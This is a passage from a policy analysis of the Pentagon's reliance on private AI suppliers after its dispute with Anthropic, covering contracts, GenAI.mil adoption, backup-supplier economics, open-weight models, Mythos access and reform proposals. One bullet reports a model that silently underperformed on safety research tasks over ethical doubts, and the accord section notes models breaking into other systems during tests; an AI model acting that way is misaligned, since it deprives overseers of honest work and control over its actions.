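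Outsiders can't easily check what the firms agreed to. In a July letter to Pete Hegseth, Senator Warren (2026) asked for the full text of all eight agreements, whether their terms were identical, and whether the Pentagon had offered any firm terms it had not offered Anthropic. Through its lawsuit, The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract records, many heavily redacted, including one contract covering OpenAI's work on classified networks.

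Even a released document may not settle what was signed. A Justice Department lawyer first told The Intercept that the OpenAI document seeking "minimal refusal rates" was the signed contract. Hours later, after the outlet contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

### ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil

The Pentagon also added suppliers for unclassified work. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini. OpenAI announced on 9 February, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), that ChatGPT would join the platform, but staff could not use it there until 31 August, when the Pentagon also added Grok. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cleared both for sensitive but unclassified information. ChatGPT's wait of nearly seven months was about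 as long as the Pentagon took to remove Claude from classified work.

GenAI.mil quickly reached a large part of the workforce. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) quotes Emil Michael saying in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 users in December. The 1.5 million is almost certainly the number of people who had ever used the platform. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts by late May, or about 44 prompts per user in more than five months. At one prompt each per day, 1.5 million people would enter 57 million prompts in 38 days.

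Growth then slowed. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported just under 1.7 million users on 2 July, and the Pentagon reported just over 1.7 million on 31 August, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. By then, most of the people who wanted to try the platform had probably done so. Existing users may have come to rely on it more, which a user count doesn't measure.

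Michael said people had used it for tasks such as writing job descriptions and drafting an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Staff could do work like this with ChatGPT instead of Gemini, so losing one supplier would matter much less here than in a system such as Maven.

Michael was also worried about computing capacity. A second model is little use in a crisis if the secure computers don't have the capacity to run it. The Pentagon asked for close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them, partly because classified work needs its own isolated cloud.

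### What a second supplier is worth

Suppose the Pentagon has a 10 percent chance each year of losing its main AI supplier, and the loss would cost it $500 million. The expected loss is $50 million a year, so the Pentagon should be willing to pay up to that much to keep a replacement that could take over immediately. If the replacement would fail at the same time in 40 percent of those cases, it helps in only the other 60 percent and is worth up to $30 million a year.

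A third supplier is worth less than the second because it matters only in the 4 percent of years when the first two both fail. Even a completely reliable one is worth no more than $20 million, and one that is also unavailable in 70 percent of those years is worth $6 million. The Pentagon would therefore get most of the protection from its second supplier.

These figures assume that the replacement is ready to use. If half the $500 million loss occurs while staff connect and test it, the second supplier is worth $15 million instead of $30 million. That is a good reason to keep two models in regular use, even though the Pentagon then has to test and maintain both. A second supplier also helps in negotiations, because once its model is connected, the Pentagon has already paid most of the cost of switching and the incumbent has less room to raise its price.

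The 40 percent is invented, but the Pentagon's suppliers do have a lot in common:

- **Chips.** Most American developers depend heavily on Nvidia's processors, though Google also designs its own. A shortage would affect several of them at once.
- **Clouds.** AWS, Microsoft and Oracle run other firms' models as well as selling their own services, so a fault in one secure cloud could take out two models.
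- **Investors.** Nvidia has invested in Reflection, and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI. If investors lost confidence in AI, several developers could have to cut back together.
- **Training methods.** OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had silently done worse work on some safety research tasks, a drop linked to the model's ethical doubts about them. A replacement trained in a similar way could have the same fault.

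It is less clear whether a dispute over usage policies would affect one supplier or several. Google and OpenAI say they have the same red lines as Anthropic, so a plan for mass surveillance might bring the Pentagon into conflict with all three. But Anthropic's dispute did not spread to its replacement, OpenAI, which announced its own deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The Pentagon's new suppliers protect it well against a dispute with one company, but they would help much less if the problem began with chips or secure data centres.

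### Open-weight models from Nvidia and Reflection

An open-weight model removes some of these risks because the Pentagon can keep its own copy and run it on any suitable computer. Nvidia's agreement covers its Nemotron models, designed for agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Reflection, founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to develop open-weight models.

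A developer cannot switch off a model running on a classified network, whether its weights are open or closed. But open weights also let the Pentagon train the model on secret material, or try to make it refuse less often, without asking the developer to do the work. The Pentagon would still be bound by the licence, but it would not have to negotiate every change.

According to TechSpot, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that openness also makes models safer and more secure. Many outside researchers can test an open-weight model, and the Pentagon can study how it works in more detail. But an enemy can download the same model and practise attacks on it, although the Pentagon could make this harder by using a privately modified version.

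The main drawback of open-weight models is that they perform worse than closed ones. Epoch AI and Mozilla both put the best open-weight models about four months behind, and Barry found a longer lag in hacking and computer defence. The lag would probably be longer still for the Pentagon, because it wants American models and most of the best open-weight ones are Chinese.

An older model can still make a good backup. Suppose an open-weight model would be available 95 percent of the times the Pentagon lost its main supplier, but could prevent only 70 percent of the damage. With the same invented figures as before, it would be worth about $33 million a year, slightly more than the closed replacement at $30 million. The comparison depends on the job. EdgeRunner's results suggest that a small open-weight model is good enough for many questions about military doctrine, but finding a new flaw in an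 enemy's software may require the best model there is.

Many of the people recommending open-weight models would benefit from their use. Nvidia sells the chips that run them and has invested in Reflection. Michael has called open-weight models a priority because he wants an American alternative to Chinese models. That is a reasonable policy aim, but it is little evidence of whether a particular model suits the military. Developers of closed models have the opposite interest, since they can't charge for tasks that a free model can do.

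The choice of Reflection deserves particular scrutiny because the start-up had not released a model for the Pentagon to judge. Republic World notes that its backers include 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm where the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. Warren asked what criteria the Pentagon had used and whether officials had discussed the award with Trump Jr. or his representatives. Her letter offered no evidence that they had. An agreement with an unproven developer may still sensibly encourage another American supplier, but it did not give the Pentagon a replacement for Claude in May.

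### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic decided that this ability made a general release too dangerous. It instead gave about 40 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find weaknesses in their own systems first. It named only 12 of the organisations.

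The National Security Agency was one of the other organisations with access to Mythos, according to two sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was arguing in court at the time that Anthropic's products threatened national security. One of the sources said other parts of the Pentagon were using Mythos too. It is unclear how the NSA used the model, but most organisations with access were checking their own systems for flaws. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the terms of the NSA's access are not public.

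Other agencies waited longer. When they asked whether they could use Mythos, the White House budget office said it was looking into the matter, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for the office then said no policy was changing. On 17 April, Dario Amodei met the White House chief of staff and the treasury secretary to discuss how the government might use the model.

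The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, was not in the first group. It got full access only in June, and the White House still had not given it clear rules for using the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

It is hard to say who was responsible for this delay. Anthropic, which had no duty to protect the whole country, chose which defenders got access first. But the White House was also negotiating over access and still had no plan for CISA two months later. Keeping the group small did have a security benefit, since each additional user was another way for the model to leak.

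Having more suppliers would not have helped much, because a second supplier protects the government only if it can match the first one's capability, and Mythos was valuable because it was better at hacking than other models. The government could exclude Anthropic from ordinary work more easily than it could ignore the company's best model. Michael continued to call Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but described Mythos as a "separate national security moment".

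### What the White House arranged

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, set out a voluntary way for the government to see some frontier models earlier. Officials were to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability, and the NSA's director would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners.

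Under the order, the government could see a model before a developer's selected partners do. This is more useful to the government than access before a public release, which is how press reports often describe the arrangement, because a developer can share a model without releasing it publicly, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. However, the order does not cover a developer that keeps its best model only for its own use, and it gives agencies no right to continued access after the 30 days.

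The order also ruled out using its voluntary framework to create a mandatory licence for releasing models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its newer Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it shut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide.

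Fortune (2026) reported that officials feared users could get around the models' safeguards. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and it lifted the controls on both models four days later. Anthropic then made commitments that included earlier government access for testing and rapid warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, according to GovConWire.

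Export controls gave the government much stronger leverage than the Pentagon's spending did, since one letter had taken two products off the market. But they are better at stopping a firm from sharing a model than at making it supply one. They can also disrupt the government's allies and the American businesses that use the model.

The government reached less formal arrangements with Anthropic's competitors. In May, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. Google gave the government one of its cyber models before releasing it in July.

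The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement. Officials have good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since publishing them could help developers train for the test and show attackers what officials consider dangerous. Hiding the rules on confidentiality and choosing partners is harder to justify. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to using "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

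Secrecy could also hinder the Pentagon's search for more suppliers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer that doesn't know the rules will find it harder to plan a release than a firm that helped draft them. The framework is also a poor fit for open-weight models, because officials cannot choose trusted partners for a model that anyone can download.

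On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. It also calls on companies to keep their models from breaking into other systems, as several had done during tests. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

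These safety measures could make the firms more dependable suppliers, but an auditor's report would not give an agency the right to use a model. The signatories met administration officials again on 3 December and agreed to appoint their internal teams and outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

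## 2024 to 2026: proposals for changing who builds and who directs

Signing more suppliers made the Pentagon less dependent on any one company, but private firms still build every frontier model it uses. Several writers and lawmakers have proposed going further. The government depends on firms for continued supply and on their decisions about how their models may be used, what to build and whom to serve. The proposals would affect different parts of this dependence.

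### Publicly owned computers and models

In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Sitaraman and Pascal propose that the federal government build its own data centres, train models on them and hire the people to do it. They would also regulate private AI firms somewhat like public utilities. One rule could stop cloud providers from developing models, much as American law once stopped railways from owning the coal companies whose coal they carried, because a railway could overcharge rival mines. Another rule would make chip makers, cloud providers and model developers serve all customers on equal terms.

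The government already has similar programmes, but Sitaraman and Pascal consider them too small and not really public. A pilot that gives researchers computing time relies on companies to contribute much of it. A contractor developed and operated the Pentagon's own platform for building AI, which ran on a private cloud. The Energy Department requested $455 million for a larger effort, which would probably have needed private infrastructure too.

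Sitaraman and Pascal don't give a total price, but the Pentagon's budget request gives some idea of the scale. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, quotes an official describing the $29.5 billion supercomputing plan as "government-owned AI infrastructure". MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* puts government-owned AI infrastructure at $46 billion, which is still only about 7 percent of the $660 billion that large American cloud companies planned to spend on AI data centres in 2026.

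The Pentagon may not get the $46 billion. The administration put it in a package that Republicans hoped to pass through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In early December, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that the package probably could not pass that way, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

Critics say that public AI would cost too much and duplicate what companies already do, and that the government could not hire or build fast enough to keep up. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that public AI would add to private investment rather than replace it, and that the government has managed urgent projects before, including the Manhattan Project and Apollo. But Apollo bought its chips from private firms, and the Manhattan Project relied on companies such as DuPont and General Electric, so both are better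 evidence that the government can fund and direct such projects than that it can build the technology itself.

Their better argument is that a public model, even if it were not the best in the world, would give the Pentagon an alternative when a supplier asked too much. The people who built it could also judge what companies were selling, which few officials can do now.

Government data centres would make the Pentagon less dependent on cloud companies for continued supply, though it would still need Nvidia's chips. If it ran Google's and OpenAI's models in them, it would still depend on those firms for everything else. A public model would free the Pentagon from private usage policies and design choices, but only for work the model could do well enough. The equal-terms rule might also stop a developer from refusing to serve the military, but it is less clear whether the rule would override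 a usage policy that applied to all customers equally.

A government that trained its own model would have no supplier limiting how it used the model. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge the US government's record of spying on civil rights leaders and collecting data in bulk, so they also want strict privacy rules and independent oversight.

### A bargain between the government and the firms

In *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Collins (2025) would leave AI development to private firms. Both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and Buchanan discloses that he advises Anthropic. They think AI companies are running into limits that only the government can remove.

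Electricity is the most expensive of these. Anthropic estimated that American AI would need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. China has sometimes added more than 90 gigawatts of clean capacity in a single month. Buchanan and Collins want companies to pay for the new power and the government to make it possible to build in a reasonable time.

They also want the government to admit more foreign scientists and help companies protect their models from spies. One study found that 70 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. The government could share intelligence about hacking attempts and help companies vet staff. Firms doing national security work would have to meet strict security standards.

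In return, companies would explain their technology to officials, help the armed forces use it and let the government test their models. Buchanan and Collins compare AI to the tank, which Britain and France invented but Germany learned to use better.

The government has begun to provide its share. On 1 December 2026, the House gave final approval to a bill that sets a general two-year deadline for environmental impact statements and shortens the time for many legal challenges, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. The bill also requires large technology users to help pay for grid upgrades, which protects households from higher bills but does not give the Pentagon a better model.

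The Pentagon also needs money to use what the companies offer. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, notes that the president directed national security agencies in a June memorandum to adopt AI faster, but an $87.6 billion emergency budget request that month included no dedicated money for the software. Military commands mostly buy such software from the accounts that also pay for training and maintenance, and the Iran war had depleted those accounts. Lackey's company sells military planning software, so it would benefit from the funding he wants.

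The main weakness of the bargain is that the two sides would deliver at different times. Once a power station is running, the government can hardly take it back, but a developer can decide with each new model what to offer the military. The promise to help also doesn't settle the hardest question, the terms of use. Anthropic and the government fell out over those terms even after Anthropic had put Claude on classified networks and built special versions for the government.

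Buchanan and Collins accept that a grand bargain would be hard to negotiate, and they expect both sides to keep revising it. The government would still have some leverage because firms will continue to need visas and protection from spies, but it would have much less leverage over power stations once it had approved them.

A bargain like this would mostly make supply more secure, by helping American developers grow and keep their data centres in the United States. It might also make the developers more willing to serve the military, but they would still write their own usage policies and decide what to build.

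### Taking over a developer

The government could instead nationalise a developer, or order it to make the model the military wants. When Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act in February 2026, it was unclear whether the law allowed this. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who used to do technical work at a frontier developer, sets the legal question aside, assumes that a determined government would get its way, and asks what it would end up with.

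In jhallard's scenario, the government first forces Anthropic to hand over an existing model without restrictions. The model falls behind its closed competitors within about three months. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR recently estimated, a model that isn't updated for a year can do tasks only about a tenth as long as the newest model can.

The government therefore demands the latest model, finds that it refuses some military requests, and makes the company retrain it. The company obeys, but the work takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and their teams have to reorganise. Investors become nervous, so the company struggles to pay for computing power it has already ordered. The government rescues the company in exchange for seats on the board, then adds reporting rules and security clearances that slow it down further.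 Customers leave, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

The argument depends on how much of a developer's value lies in its staff. According to jhallard, nobody has a reliable method for building a frontier model, so a lot depends on the judgement of a few researchers. Many of them are already rich, and they can easily move to a competitor. Meta offered researchers from other firms tens of millions of dollars each, yet in jhallard's view it had not caught up with the leaders. A government could seize the chips and weights, but it could not make people work 80-hour weeks on something they objected to.

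Taking over a frontier AI firm could be very expensive because the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for private property it takes. Taxpayers might pay the full market price for a firm, and the employees who made it worth that much might resign soon afterward.

The scenario is invented, almost every step in it goes badly, and staff may have less power than jhallard thinks. Staff protests led Google to leave Project Maven in 2018, but protests did not stop its classified deal in 2026. This is weak evidence about how many staff would leave a company that the government had taken over, because working there is different from working for a company that chooses a military contract.

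jhallard also gives the best reply to the argument. Developers are trying to automate their own research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is easy to damage, but one run by 15 executives with mostly automated research would look much more like an ordinary defence contractor. The government might therefore gain control more safely by waiting for that automation, though nobody knows how long it would take.

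Nationalisation would legally remove all four kinds of dependence, since the government would own the model and decide how to use it, but in practice the government would still depend on the researchers for the next model. Ordering a developer to supply an existing model would achieve less, because the government would get only the current version and the developer would have little reason to do its best on the next.

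### Competition policy

In *Antitrust and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Foster and Arnold (2020) asked whether breaking up the largest technology firms would help or harm the Pentagon. They wanted to know whether smaller firms would innovate more and be more willing and able to sell to the military, and whether their technology would leak more easily to rivals.

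They did not claim to know the answers. A breakup would probably leave each firm with less data and computing power, and perhaps a smaller research budget. The government could offset some of this by creating shared data and computing resources. Large firms' data is useful to American intelligence agencies, but keeping so much of it in one place makes it an attractive target for foreign spies.

Defence officials have sometimes sided with large suppliers. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger asked the attorney general to drop the antitrust case against AT&T because the company's network was essential to military communications, but the government went ahead and broke up the company.

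By May 2025, CSET had gone from asking questions to recommending action. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled about two-thirds of the world's cloud market. Most AI developers rent computers from at least one of these companies, even when they compete with that company's models. For example, OpenAI agreed in January 2023 to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider in exchange for $10 billion in cash and computing credits.

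Corrigan wants the government to increase competition in cloud computing, give smaller developers a fairer chance, and stop large firms from favouring their own AI products in app stores and other marketplaces. It could require cloud providers to make their services work together and ban the fees they charge customers for moving data out. It could also open a public cloud, or use antitrust law to separate the big firms' clouds from their other businesses. Apart from the public cloud, most of these measures would cost the government less than building its own models. But antitrust cases take years, and the damage may be done before a judge decides.

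The big firms say the United States needs their size to compete with China. Sundar Pichai has argued that a country should want "big, successful companies", and Mark Zuckerberg has warned that breaking up American firms would let Chinese ones dominate. Corrigan thinks the argument has some merit, because the large firms have the most data, money and computing power. If they declined, American leadership in AI would almost certainly suffer.

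But a breakup would leave much of that capacity in the new companies. Corrigan also argues that protected firms become complacent. AT&T invented an answering machine and kept it off the market for fear of hurting its telephone business. After the 1956 settlement opened its patents, follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by about 15 percent. But Corrigan cites research finding that too much competition can also discourage innovation, because rivals copy new products before the inventor has earned much from them.

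OpenAI's deal with Microsoft supports arguments both for and against separating cloud providers from AI development. It made a promising start-up dependent on an established firm, but OpenAI needed enormous amounts of computing power, and Microsoft could provide it. If the government separates the two businesses, it will have to make sure that new developers can still raise enough money to pay for that much computing power.

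Easier movement between clouds would reduce the Pentagon's lock-in and make its supply more reliable, but it would have less effect on firms' usage policies or what they build. Separating Google's cloud from its models, for instance, would still leave the Pentagon with the same three frontier developers on its classified networks. More competition would change that only if it eventually produced a new developer that was good enough and willing to do military work.

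A breakup looks unlikely for now. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in early 2026 that the Justice Department's settlement with Ticketmaster showed aggressive breakups were out of favour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* warns that standard antitrust remedies, such as making firms share data, could have unintended consequences.

### Rules made by Congress

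Axios also warned that the Pentagon's action against Anthropic could lead the government to regulate AI one contract at a time, leaving companies unsure what it expected of them. Congress could prevent this by setting rules for all suppliers, or for the Pentagon itself.

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill on frontier AI contractors. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed rules. Companies would then have to tell the Pentagon:

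- how they protect their models, and who has access to the weights and training
- within 72 hours, about national security incidents such as the theft of weights
- within seven days of finding that they are material, about serious weaknesses in a model or worrying behaviour by it
- at least every 90 days, that the information they have given is still accurate and complete

The Pentagon cannot learn most of this by testing a finished model. But a company can report only the problems it has noticed, and it would have some discretion over which ones count as serious. The rules would also add costs for firms that get less than 1 percent of their revenue from the Pentagon, and a developer that disliked the rules could turn down large military contracts.

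The Pentagon would learn more about its suppliers under the reporting rules, but the rules would not settle what it may do with their models, so they would not have resolved the dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The sponsors could fairly reply that the bill is a first step that uses the Pentagon's purchases to improve safety while Congress works on wider rules. A separate law on surveillance with commercial data would do more to reduce dependence on firms' usage policies, because firms would have less reason to write their own limits if the law already set them.

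The Banks–Gillibrand bill would mainly help maintain supply, by alerting the Pentagon to theft and sabotage, and address problems with what firms choose to build, by revealing faults sooner. Companies could still decide whom to serve.

If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The quickest way to pass it would be to add it to the annual defence bill, which sets Pentagon policy and authorises spending. The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate version had passed only in committee when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two in October.

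The two chambers still had to agree on a final text of the bill after the November elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a push from both parties to include limits on chip exports to China in the bill, which was still unfinished.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and have promised much closer oversight of AI companies and Pentagon contracts. They will be able to hold hearings and demand documents. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so any new law on military AI will need Republican support.

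### Countries without a leading developer

Most governments could not choose among these proposals because they have no frontier developer to regulate or take over. France has tried to get some of the same benefits by supporting a national supplier. In January 2026, its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023. The agreement gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models, which run on French infrastructure. The ministry's AI agency oversees the work.

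One drawback for France is that Mistral's models are behind the best American ones. But relying on American firms has risks that the Pentagon does not face. In June 2026, for example, French users lost access to Anthropic's newest models because of American export controls that had nothing to do with them. Buchanan and Collins worry that a foreign government could do something similar to American companies that moved their data centres abroad.

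The Mistral agreement makes it much less likely that a foreign government or company will cut off the French military or dictate how it uses a model. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, so France could keep running those even if the company failed. But Mistral needs Nvidia's chips to train new models, and France has no other developer of similar standing. If the ministry fell out with Mistral as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, it would probably have to choose between a weaker French model and a foreign one.
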